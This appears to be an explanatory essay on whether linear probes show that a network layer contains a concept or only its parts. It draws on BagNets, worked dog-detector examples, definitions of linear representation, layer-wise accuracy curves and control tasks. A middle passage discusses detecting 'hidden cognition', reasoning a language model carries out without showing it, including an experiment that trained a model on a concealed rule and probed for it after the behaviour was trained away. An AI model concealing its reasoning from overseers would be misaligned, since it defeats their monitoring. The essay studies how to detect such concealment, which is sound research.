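*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes an image classifier that has to rely on local evidence. It is a modified version of ResNet-50, a widely used network, in which each neuron in the last convolutional layer can respond only to a small square patch of the picture. The network represents each patch as 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every ImageNet category. The network then averages the scores over all the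 patches, so a patch's position doesn't affect the result. The paper calls these networks BagNets because they treat a picture as a bag of local features.

A BagNet closely resembles a linear probe on a layer of parts. Averaging and taking a weighted sum can be done in either order, so the network would give the same output if it averaged each neuron's activation over the whole picture and then applied the linear classifier once. No neuron before the averaging receives input from an area larger than a patch.

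The pictures were 224 pixels on each side, and Brendel and Bethge tried patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. With 17-pixel patches, each covering less than 1 per cent of the picture, the BagNet reached 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which cover about 2 per cent, it reached 87.6 per cent. Systems from before deep learning that counted local features had reached up to 75 per cent.

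The mistakes were the kind we would expect from adding up parts. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, which made flamingos easy to confuse with storks. They recognised book jackets by the text on the cover, so writing on T-shirts also counted as evidence of a book jacket. For one picture of a cleaver, the network answered "Granny Smith" because the edges of sliced green cucumber looked enough like apples. VGG-16, an ordinary network that isn't restricted to patches, also got that picture wrong.

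Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a purely additive classifier more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the classifier ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle. Similarly, a picture of five snouts could score higher for "dog" than a picture of a dog.

They then tested how closely ordinary networks behave in the same way. In an additive classifier, the effect of masking several distant patches together equals the sum of the effects of masking each alone. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent on pictures that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, keeping the local features but losing the overall shapes. People found many of these pictures very hard to recognise. VGG-16 has the same design as the scene classifier in which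 Bau and colleagues counted detectors for 51 kinds of object. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but some "object detectors" might be adding up local parts.

Deeper networks were less additive. In ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, distant parts of a picture interacted more strongly, and masking small patches affected their predictions less. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet relied on most, about an eighth of the picture, VGG-16's average probability for its leading category fell to 0.15, while ResNet-152's fell only to 0.37. BagNets show that adding up local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that every network works that way.

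BagNets also differ from the three-neuron layer in two ways. The processing inside each 33-pixel patch is nonlinear, so it could detect an arrangement of parts or even a whole dog in the distance. And Brendel and Bethge trained the network together with its linear classifier, which encouraged the network to learn features that are useful when added up, whereas a probe has to use the features a frozen network already has. The results are still strong evidence that adding up parts rarely gives the wrong answer on ordinary photographs. A probe may therefore score 90 per cent on such photographs without having to recognise a whole dog.

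### Taking a probe's score apart

A linear probe computes a sum, so researchers can work out how much each part contributed. In the noisy-parts example, they only need to read off the weights. This is harder in a real layer, where each neuron may mix several features from earlier layers. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a sparse dictionary to trace a probe's total back through a language model. They point out that a probe's success does not show which features make it fire or how the model assembles them.

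One of Palit and colleagues' probes detected toxic text in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They identified features that contributed to the probe's total but not to the model's choice of next word. Removing these features lowered the average total from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the most likely next word. They conclude that the model uses separate machinery to represent a concept internally and to produce output.

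Removing the snout neuron would lower a dog probe's total even in a layer with no dog feature. Similarly, the experiment identifies features that the toxicity probe relies on, but the model may never have combined them into a value for "toxic". It is also less surprising that the next word didn't change, because the researchers had deliberately left out the features they had traced to it.

Sparse dictionaries can make the same error as the dog probe, combining parts that the model uses separately. Apollo Research describes a hypothetical model that represents red and blue squares and circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four entries would still learn one for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue circle", because it can then describe each object with a single active entry.

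## When does a layer count as containing the concept itself?

In the exact-conjunction example, a linear probe classifies every picture correctly whether or not the layer has a dog neuron. If only the layer with the dog neuron contains "dog", accurate classification is too weak a standard. Researchers also use three other standards, and a layer can meet some but not others: whether a weighted sum can reproduce the dog value itself within a small error, whether the network itself has computed that value with a nonlinear step, and whether later layers use it.

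### Sorting pictures and reading off a value

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give exact definitions. Write h(x) for the layer's activation on picture x, and f(x) for the concept's value, which is 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. A layer represents the concept weakly if there is a direction r such that

r·h(x₁) < r·h(x₂) whenever f(x₁) = 0 and f(x₂) = 1

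This means that every dog gets a higher total than every other picture, so a threshold can separate them. The stricter definition, ε-linear representation, has a tolerance ε. The weighted sum, which may include a constant, must come close to the value itself on every picture:

|r·h(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x

In the exact-conjunction example, snout + fur + eyes satisfies the weak definition, because it equals 3 for dogs and at most 2 for everything else. But no weighted sum of the three neurons gets within less than 1/3 of the dog value on every picture. To see why, let g be any weighted sum of the three plus a constant. Whatever the weights are,

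2 × g(all three) = g(snout, fur) + g(snout, eyes) + g(fur, eyes) − g(none)

because each weight appears twice on both sides, as does the constant once the subtraction is done. None of the four pictures on the right is a dog, so g must be within ε of 0 for each of them. The right side is then less than 4ε, which makes g(all three) less than 2ε. But a picture with all three parts is a dog, so g(all three) must also be more than 1 − ε. Both can hold only if ε is greater than 1/3.

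The closest sum is (snout + fur + eyes − 1)/3. It gives −1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for pictures with zero, one, two and three parts. With a dog neuron that computes max(0, snout + fur + eyes − 2), the error drops to zero.

With a tolerance of ε = 0.4, the layer without a dog neuron would count as containing the concept. For a concept that requires n independent parts, the smallest possible error is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 1/4 for two parts and 0.45 for ten. As n grows, it approaches 1/2, the error from answering "one half" every time. The tolerance must therefore be below 1/4 to exclude every layer that holds only the parts of such a concept.

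Hänni and colleagues also describe an intermediate definition, which they trace to Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. It allows the readout to replace negative totals with zero, and it limits the average squared error instead of the worst error. By this definition, the layer without a dog neuron represents "dog" perfectly, because the readout can compute max(0, snout + fur + eyes − 2), the same calculation a dog neuron would do inside the network.

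Each of these definitions also has to specify a collection of pictures. If the collection has no near misses, the three neurons that detect parts satisfy even the strictest definition. Real photographs make the definitions harder to satisfy. In the noisy-parts example, the three neurons fail even the weak definition, because some dogs show none of the parts and some pictures without dogs show all three.

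Lee and colleagues deal with this by requiring only that the average loss stay below a stated tolerance, for a given model, layer, concept and collection. Whether a layer passes then depends on which loss is used. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the noisy-parts layer passes with a tolerance of 0.05. In the exact-conjunction example, the share of wrong answers is zero but the average squared error is 1/16. Lee and colleagues call this kind of claim "representation formation" to distinguish it from claims about use. The name slightly overstates the claim, because a layer can meet the condition when it has formed only representations of snout, fur and eyes.

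### What the stricter definition buys

Hänni and colleagues prefer the stricter definition because it guarantees that later layers can build on a feature. If weighted sums reproduce A and B within ε, a neuron that computes max(0, A + B − 1) reproduces "A and B" within 2ε. Errors grow over repeated steps, but Hänni and colleagues also construct layers that reduce them. Weak representation gives no such guarantee, because the weighted sums for dogs and for other pictures can be arbitrarily close.

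Their example resembles the one above in which snout and fur neurons output graded values and a part counts as present above 0.5. They state as a theorem that no further layer, however wide, can make "both present" linearly separable. This is too strong under their own weak definition. Three neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two values:

min(snout, fur) = ½ [max(0, snout + fur) − max(0, snout − fur) − max(0, fur − snout)]

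This exceeds 0.5 exactly when both parts are present. But no such layer can reproduce the yes-or-no value with an error below 1/2 on every picture, because that value jumps from 0 to 1 between nearly identical activations, while a neuron's output changes gradually. So the example supports the stricter definition, but for a narrower reason than the theorem gives.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the way a layer holds a feature from the way a probe reads it. On their account, a layer represents features linearly if its activation is a sum in which each feature's value multiplies a direction of its own:

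h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

A feature is linearly accessible if some direction b exists for which b·h is within ε of the feature's value. In the layer without a dog neuron, h is a sum with terms for snout, fur and eyes but none for "dog". A dog probe still has weights, but they don't correspond to any direction along which the network has added a dog value.

Even when a layer has both a direction that carries a feature and a probe direction that reads it, the two can differ. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, the directions that carry "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the cat probe is at right angles to the "happy" direction, so it recovers "cat" exactly. They also prove that if at most k features are on at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoder is allowed, but roughly with k² when the decoder must be linear. A layer can therefore hold features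 that no linear probe recovers well.

### What counts as computing it?

A small readout error suggests that a nonlinear step has already happened, but not that training produced that step to represent the concept. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights almost certainly ε-linearly represents "A and B" for every pair of its input features, as long as few features are on at once.

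The readout for "snout and fur" compares two groups of neurons. It gives a positive weight to neurons that snout and fur push in the same direction, and a negative weight to neurons they push in opposite directions. If only one feature is on, the groups respond equally on average and cancel out. If both are on, the first group responds more strongly. The layer has computed "snout and fur" in the sense that a weighted sum can now recover a value that no weighted sum could recover before. But the same is true of "snout and wheel" and every other pair. Hänni and colleagues conclude that even a direction explaining 80 per cent of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that a model uses the concept.

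A layer could also contain an explicit dog feature without having a dog neuron, because the feature could be spread over many neurons that serve other purposes too. Another of Hänni and colleagues' constructions represents pairs of features this way. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would be very wasteful. Instead, each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets include both snout and fur then indicates whether both are on.

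Palit and colleagues found that the shape of the circuit behind a probe predicts how accurate the probe will be at different layers, well beyond what layer depth alone predicts. For toxicity, the clearest sign of an accurate layer was that a few features accounted for much of the influence on the probe. But this pattern can't distinguish a layer that contains the dog concept from one that contains only its parts, because a dog probe that adds up snout, fur and eyes also relies on a few strong features.

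The table applies the standards to the exact-conjunction example.

| Standard | Snout, fur and eye neurons only | With a dog neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A probe classifies every picture correctly | Yes | Yes |
| A weighted sum gives the dog value once negative totals become zero | Yes | Yes |
| A weighted sum alone gives the dog value within less than 1/3 | No | Yes |
| The network has computed the dog value | No | Yes |
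| Later layers use the dog value | There is no such value yet | Depends on their weights |

### Couldn't the next neuron do the same?

A good reply to the dog-detector warning is that a single neuron in the next layer could compute whatever a linear probe computes. If that neuron has the probe's weights w and constant b, its output max(0, w·h + b) is above zero exactly when the probe answers "dog". The probed layer therefore already holds the information in a form the network can use immediately, unlike the pixels.

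The reply is even stronger at the last layer before the output. An image classifier usually computes each category's score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its output step is a linear probe trained along with the rest of the network. If that layer held snouts, fur and eyes separately, the network would recognise dogs by adding them up, and it would seem pedantic to object that there was no dog neuron before the output.

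For some purposes, all that matters is whether the concept is available to later layers. An engineer who wants to stop those layers from using a concept should worry about anything that one neuron could recover, even if the network has not computed it yet.

But a combination of parts can be available without the network computing or using it, and far too many combinations are available. Twenty part neurons allow more than a million combinations of two or more parts, including "snout, fur and eyes" but also "snout, wheel and beak". A single neuron in the next layer could detect any one of them. Which ones the network goes on to compute depends on the weights of its later layers, and a probe trained on the current layer doesn't depend on those weights.

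*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a successful linear probe as showing that the network has organised its information so that features are linearly separable. In the dog example, the network organised only the snouts, fur and eyes. Dogs became separable as a by-product, along with many unnamed combinations of these features. The same paper gives the example of jet streams, which can be present in a system's dynamics without an explicit variable for them. A classifier with the right background knowledge could recover them. For the dog probe, the researcher's labels provide that knowledge.

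### When the answer is hard to compute

The dog probe can complete the network's computation because so little of it remains. An online exchange about detecting hidden cognition, meaning reasoning that a language model carries out but doesn't show, includes an argument for probes based on this observation. If a linear probe consistently retrieves the answers to a hard computational problem, the model must have done nearly all of the computation, because a weighted sum is too simple to have done it.

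Factoring is the extreme case. Suppose a model is given a large number n that is the product of two primes, p and q, with p the smaller, and a linear probe can tell what remainder p leaves when divided by 3. The remainder of n shows only whether p and q leave the same remainder, so the model must have done much of the work of factoring n, even if it never computed the remainder of p. The argument's proponent conceded that it leaves a small gap, because if a problem takes ten layers to solve, the model might supply nine and the probe the tenth.

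The problem also needs to be hard for the probe. One test proposed in the exchange is the knapsack problem, in which the model must choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. With only ten items, a probe could do fairly well by favouring items that are light and valuable, which takes only a weighted sum. A good score should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score from that weighted sum alone.

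*An experiment on hidden cognition* describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to include a word such as "surprising" whenever a user's biographical details satisfied a branching rule. Each prompt contained those details and a request to explain some topic. For an employed man, the rule depended on whether he had a doctorate, and for an unemployed man, on whether he was married. Two more branches covered women.

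Half the examples satisfied the rule. Before the model had learned the rule, the best probe was already right 74 per cent of the time. Judging by the frequencies in the data, a probe that used only gender would be right about 65 per cent of the time, so the best probe was probably combining several details. After the model had trained on 100,000 examples, a probe at layer 13 was right every time.

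No weighted sum of the separate details could do that. The rule accepts an employed, unmarried man with a doctorate and an unemployed, married man without one. If the two men swap employment status, it rejects both. The accepted pair and the rejected pair have the same details in total, so a weighted sum would give both pairs the same total score, but the accepted pair would need a higher one. The same contradiction ruled out a probe for "face or rear". So the model must have combined some of the details itself. It may still have represented the branches of the rule separately, with the probe adding them up.

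Further training then removed the behaviour within about 200 examples, but the probe remained about 90 per cent accurate, and it was still about 85 per cent accurate after 10,000 examples. These scores are much harder to interpret, according to the write-up. They could come from a weakened version of the whole rule or from a few surviving branches.

The precursor worry therefore applies when the last step is easy, however hard the earlier steps were. Detecting snouts from pixels is difficult, and an accurate dog probe on a middle layer is good evidence that the network has done it. But combining snouts, fur and eyes into "dog" takes only a weighted sum and a threshold, which the probe can compute itself, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network had already combined them. If no weighted sum of simpler features comes close to the concept, a high score is much stronger evidence that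 the layer contains the concept itself.

### Information, use and error

Philosophers have long distinguished representing something from merely correlating with it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes a tradition that starts from carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. Snouts, fur and eyes carry information about dogs in much the same way. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) holds that a layer represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property, the network also uses that information for its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property.

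Harding tests for information with a probe. If the probe's average penalty is low enough, we can conclude that the layer reduces our uncertainty about the property by at least a certain amount. In the noisy-parts example, knowing the three neurons' outputs reduces our uncertainty about whether a picture shows a dog from 1 bit to about 0.21 bits. The neurons therefore carry about 0.79 bits and presumably pass the test. The condition is weak on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

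To test whether the network uses a property, we edit the activation so that probes become less certain about that property, then check whether the network's output gets worse. The edit must leave other properties unchanged. In Harding's example, a model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" to complete the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us". An edit meant to erase whether the nouns are singular or plural might also damage information about the sentence's grammatical structure. If the model then got the verb wrong, we wouldn't know which loss caused the error.

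In the exact-conjunction layer without a dog neuron, no edit can meet this condition, because the answer to "is it a dog?" can't change while the snout, fur and eye values stay the same. The condition therefore implies that the network can't be using "dog" separately from its parts, which seems right. But Harding calls the condition demanding and expects researchers to relax it in practice. If they allow the parts to change, erasing those parts will damage dog recognition, and researchers will wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of "dog" itself.

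The test isn't straightforward even if we add a dog neuron. After we edit that neuron, a probe that reads the parts will still detect the dog. Harding counts only probes that are plausible stand-ins for how later layers read the activation, so we would need a reason to exclude this one. Harding largely leaves open which probes qualify.

The possibility of error separates the two layers more clearly. When the input is a fox, the snout, fur and eye neurons in both layers fire correctly. A probe on these neurons classifies the fox as a dog, but the layer without a dog neuron contains no false value. If the dog neuron in the other layer fires, that layer does contain one. Harding's own test is less clear-cut, because it depends on how later layers use the activation. If they would treat any animal with those three parts as a dog, even the layer without a dog neuron might count as misrepresenting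 the fox.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the error condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Without that condition, we can distinguish the two layers only by the test for use, which requires knowing how later layers read them.

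## Does rising accuracy from layer to layer show where a concept is formed?

Researchers often fit a separate probe to every layer of a network and plot the probes' accuracy against depth. The curve only shows how accurately a linear probe can detect the concept at each layer, so a rise doesn't establish where the network forms the concept. Accuracy can rise before the network has computed the concept, and it can stay the same at the layer where the network does compute it.

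### The original curves

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio. They used a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand ImageNet categories, and fitted probes for those categories to its input and to the output of each of its 16 blocks of layers. To keep the probes small, they averaged each neuron's activation map over the whole picture. At the input, this would leave only the average red, green and blue values.

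| Position | Numbers per picture | Probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth. In Inception v3, after two weeks of training, it fell almost as steadily.

Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because training pushes only the last layer, which feeds a linear output step, to make the categories linearly separable. Any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They suspected that the steady improvement reflected something fundamental about deep networks, but did not establish why it occurs.

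The curves also helped find faults. A deliberately extreme network of 128 layers learned to classify handwritten digits only when a connection let the signal bypass the first half. Probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. The network's overall error would not have revealed this.

### Easier to read, but no more informative

A rising curve can't mean that information about the label is arriving, because each layer has only the output of earlier layers to work with. If Y is the label, X the picture, and h₁ and h₂ two successive layers, then

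I(Y; h₂) ≤ I(Y; h₁) ≤ I(Y; X)

The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can carry more information about Y than the pixels do. When half the photographs show dogs, that is at most one bit about "dog or no dog". Alain and Bengio concluded that the layers must be changing the form of the information, and illustrated this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the file.

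A network doesn't even need to discard irrelevant detail for the curve to rise. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a 300-layer image classifier in which every layer is reversible, so that the picture can be recomputed from any layer's activations. The amount of information therefore stays constant until the final classification step. The network misclassified 26.7 per cent of ImageNet pictures, against 24.7 per cent for a standard ResNet. A linear classifier fitted to successive layers still improved steadily, with a sharper rise over the last three. (The researchers averaged the activations over the picture first, so each classifier received only part of what its layer held.)

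Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved something similar for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under standard training, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), so the whole prompt can in principle be recovered from those activations.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give "easier to read" an exact meaning. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that a layer h carries about a label Y is then

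I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when given h, where the penalty is −log p and p is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without h. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and then it can't grow from layer to layer, but computation can increase it when V is limited. Similarly, an encrypted message contains everything in the original text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it.

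In the exact-conjunction example, whether adding a dog neuron increases usable information depends on the choice of V. If V contains all logistic regressions, usable information stays the same. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed error spread, usable information is proportional to the variance they explain, as Xu and colleagues show, so the dog neuron raises it from 3/7 of the maximum to the maximum.

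### A curve for the dog detector

Suppose a network detects one more part at each layer, with the frequencies from the noisy-parts example. The layers also encode how the parts are arranged, but at first in a form that a linear probe can't read. The 99 per cent in the last row is an assumption, and the other figures follow from the example.

| Layer | What a linear probe can read | Accuracy | Usable information |
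|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snout | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | Snout and fur | 90% | 0.69 bits |
| 3 | Snout, fur and eyes | 95% | 0.79 bits |
| 4 | The same, plus a dog neuron that fires when at least two parts are visible | 95% | 0.79 bits |
| 5 | A better dog neuron, which also depends on the arrangement of the parts | 99% | 0.92 bits |

The network first computes a value for "dog" at layer 4, where neither measure changes. The largest rise in accuracy, from the 50 per cent expected from guessing to 90 per cent, is at layer 1, which has only a snout detector. Layer 5 improves on layer 4, but the network already has a dog neuron by then.

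Accuracy and usable information also change differently from layer to layer. Adding fur improves the probe's probabilities, so usable information rises, but accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Accuracy then steps up at layer 3, although nothing special happens there.

Some real curves are too smooth to show which layer forms a concept. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used linear regression to predict the next token from each layer of more than a dozen open models. Within a model, each layer multiplied the share of variance left unexplained by roughly the same factor, about 0.993 in GPT-1. They conclude that all layers matter equally for forming features. The measurement is weak support for that conclusion, because the regression predicts the token's index number in the vocabulary, which is largely arbitrary.

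### Is a sudden jump better evidence?

A jump does suggest that something changed at a particular layer. Palit and colleagues choose where to study a concept by finding its "belief point", the layer where the probe's average total for positive examples rises most from the previous layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity.

A rise in a probe's accuracy at one layer doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is formed there. If snout, fur and eye detectors all appear in the same layer, a dog probe's accuracy can jump from 50 to 95 per cent even though there is no dog neuron. The belief point has another weakness, because doubling every activation doubles the probe's total even though the probe separates the examples no better.

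Accuracy may also rise because the probe receives more inputs. ResNet-50's biggest improvement, from 51 to 41 per cent error, came at block 14, where the probe's inputs doubled from 1,024 numbers to 2,048. Two earlier doublings made almost no difference, so the extra inputs probably don't explain the whole improvement, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of better features.

Probe accuracy can jump from one layer to the next even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed their small digit classifier before training, when its weights were random. The probe's error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in later layers, and most of the improvement came at the first step that replaces negative values with zero. An untrained network has not formed the concept of a "7", but its random features make sevens easier to separate from other digits. Running the same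 probes on an untrained copy of a network would show how much of a jump comes from the network's design alone.

In language models, probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even for information that was present in the input. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that identify the input token at each position. Their accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell in the middle, rose again later, and fell near the end. The later rise can't show where the model forms the token's identity, because the token was the input.

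The layer where probe accuracy peaks doesn't reliably show where a concept is formed either. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that an intermediate layer, often near the middle of the model, outperformed the last layer on nearly every task. In image classifiers, accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, but those probes predicted the same categories the network had learned to output. A language model's last layer is used to predict the next token, so there is less reason to expect other concepts to be easiest to read there.

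The peak also depends on how the researcher reads the layer. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared 25 language models on 13 datasets. When they averaged the activations over all tokens, the best layer was an early one in 61 per cent of runs. When they read only a special token that summarises the text, the best layer was a late one in 67 per cent. Models trained to compare sentences peaked early with averaging and near the end with a single token. Changing the readout doesn't change where a model forms a concept, so the position of the peak alone can't show where that happens.

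### Probing the input first

The readout matters most at the beginning, as Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B in *What are They Thinking?* (2026). They trained probes to detect ambition in short texts. In a typical pair of texts, one described a person aiming to reach a million followers and the other a person who needs the followers to see something. Before its first layer, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A probe on the last token's embedding was right about half the time, as expected, since a final full stop carries little information about ambition. After one layer, accuracy was 81 per cent.

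Accuracy rose because the first layer let the last position receive information from the other words, although the rise looks like a concept forming in a single step. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, a probe reached 87 per cent before the model had done any processing. The data-processing inequality applies to a whole layer, so a single position can gain information that was elsewhere in the text.

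Words such as "aim" and "reach" each provide some evidence of ambition, and the probe on the averaged embeddings adds it up, much like the dog probe. The best last-token score among the tabulated layers was 92 per cent. Of the 42 points between guessing and that score, 37 were available from the words alone, which leaves about five to attribute to the model's processing.

The model does still add something. Abdelwahab and colleagues also tested stories of 32 sentences in which only two expressed the concept. The output of the probe on the last token at layer 13 rose and fell with those sentences, while the running average lost the pattern. Short texts had made the task too easy to reveal this difference.

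The same baseline changes the interpretation of a well-known result. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations, probing from layer 1 onwards, and described such findings as ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with the input included. The table shows the share of variance the probes explained for places outside their training data.

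| What the probe reads | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors from an older method | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, average embedding of the whole name | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A probe for location reaches more than half of its final score before the first layer. Word vectors reflect which words tend to appear together, and this is enough to estimate roughly where a named place is. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of southern places lie closer to "dengue". These associations are precursors of location, as fur is a precursor of "dog".

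According to Barenholtz, processing in context accounts for most of the rise to 0.88. But the improvement lies mainly in identifying the right country. A predictor given only each place's true country explains 96 to 97 per cent of the variance, and within countries even Llama-2's probe orders places poorly. Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding can't distinguish a map from word associations, not that language models lack a map. He recommends reporting every such decoding result beside this baseline and stating what kind of improvement the model makes on it.

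*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to measure the improvement directly. If B is the baseline, such as the input embeddings, and h is a later layer's activation, then

gain = score on [B; h] − score on [B; 0]

The first probe receives both lists of numbers, and the second receives B with zeros in place of h. A positive gain means the layer makes something readable that wasn't readable from the baseline. If B consists of the three part values, layer 5 of the dog network would show a gain but layer 4 would not, even though the dog neuron first appears in layer 4.

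A probe that fails at the input doesn't settle the matter either. In the blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B on phrases such as "wonderful" and "not terrible", where the sentiment depends on both the adjective and the negation. This is XOR, so neither word helps alone. The probe scored 50 per cent on the input embeddings and 100 per cent by layer 8. The model must have combined the two words in some way by then, but it needn't have computed the overall sentiment. If P is 1 for a positive adjective and N is 1 for a negation, then

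P XOR N = P + N − 2 × (P and N)

A layer that holds P, N and a feature for negated praise such as "not wonderful" is therefore enough, because the probe can add up those three.

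## Which tests tell a concept from its parts?

Researchers can most directly test whether a probe detects dogs or dog parts by showing the network pictures that contain one without the other. They can also compare the probe's score with that of a control, or work out which features contribute to its output.

### Foxes, hidden parts and scrambled dogs

In the noisy-parts example, a fox showing all three parts gets a total of 5.21, so the probe classifies it as a dog with 99 per cent confidence. On a test set of half dogs and half foxes, all with the three parts visible, the probe labels every animal a dog, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. No other probe on those three neurons would do better, because their activations are the same for both animals.

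This failure is hard to see on an ordinary test set. Only 4 in every 1,000 pictures without a dog show all three parts, so misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

| Picture | Probe that adds up the three parts | Probe that reads a whole-dog feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fox or wolf, all parts visible | Dog (5.21) | Not a dog, if the network has learned the difference |
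| Dog with snout and eyes hidden | Not a dog (−2.77) | Dog, if the rest of the body is enough |
| Dog cut up and rearranged | Dog (5.21) | Not a dog, if the feature depends on arrangement |

A probe can fail on foxes even when the layer has combined the parts into a value of its own. For example, the layer may have a dog neuron that fires whenever at least two parts are visible, so it also fires at foxes. Using only foxes that the network labels correctly helps, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because a later layer may distinguish foxes from dogs.

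A success can mislead too, because a probe can reject foxes while still adding up parts. Suppose the layer also has a neuron for reddish fur. If the researcher includes foxes among the "not dog" pictures when fitting the probe, the probe will give that neuron a negative weight and reject most foxes, but it would still classify a grey wolf as a dog. Fitting with foxes therefore tests what a linear probe could get from the layer. To test what the original probe reads, the researcher has to leave foxes out of the fitting set.

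Hiding parts is more informative if we measure the probe's total instead of its yes-or-no answer. In the noisy-parts example, hiding the snout lowers the total by about 4.4 whether the eyes are visible (from 5.21 to 0.81) or hidden (from 1.62 to −2.77). The drop is always the same for a probe that only adds up parts. If hiding the snout lowers the total more when the other parts are visible, something before the probe's output has combined them. The researcher also has to check the part neurons, because a grey box over the snout might weaken the eye neuron's response too.

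Results from scrambled pictures are harder to interpret, because ordinary networks such as VGG-16 often still classify a scrambled picture as the original object. A dog probe that gives a positive result for a scrambled dog may therefore be reading the network's own dog feature accurately.

### Controls for a probe that learns too much

Researchers designed most standard controls to detect a different problem, in which the probe learns the task from its labels instead of reading the answer from the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word received one of the 45 labels at random and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe could do well on the control task only by identifying each word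 and memorising its label.

The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

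All four probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have memorised most of its answers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe's result depends on its own capacity as well as on the representations it is trained on.

A probe can have high selectivity even if it only adds up parts. A control task for dogs might give each individual animal or object a random label and keep that label across all photographs of the individual. The snout, fur and eye neurons don't show which individual is in the picture, so a probe on them would be right about half the time on the control task. Its selectivity in the noisy-parts example would be 95 − 50 = 45 points, close to the maximum of 50. Selectivity would therefore be high for a layer with no dog feature, although Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates that the layer "genuinely encodes the target property".

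Hewitt and Liang noticed a problem close to the precursor problem. Their nonlinear probe often labelled the word "Systems" in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, when the correct label was singular. They suspected that the probe had found separate signs of a plural and of a name and combined them itself. They thought a linear probe was less able to do this, and theirs made the mistake less often. But a linear probe can also compute "plural and a name", because it is an AND of two features.

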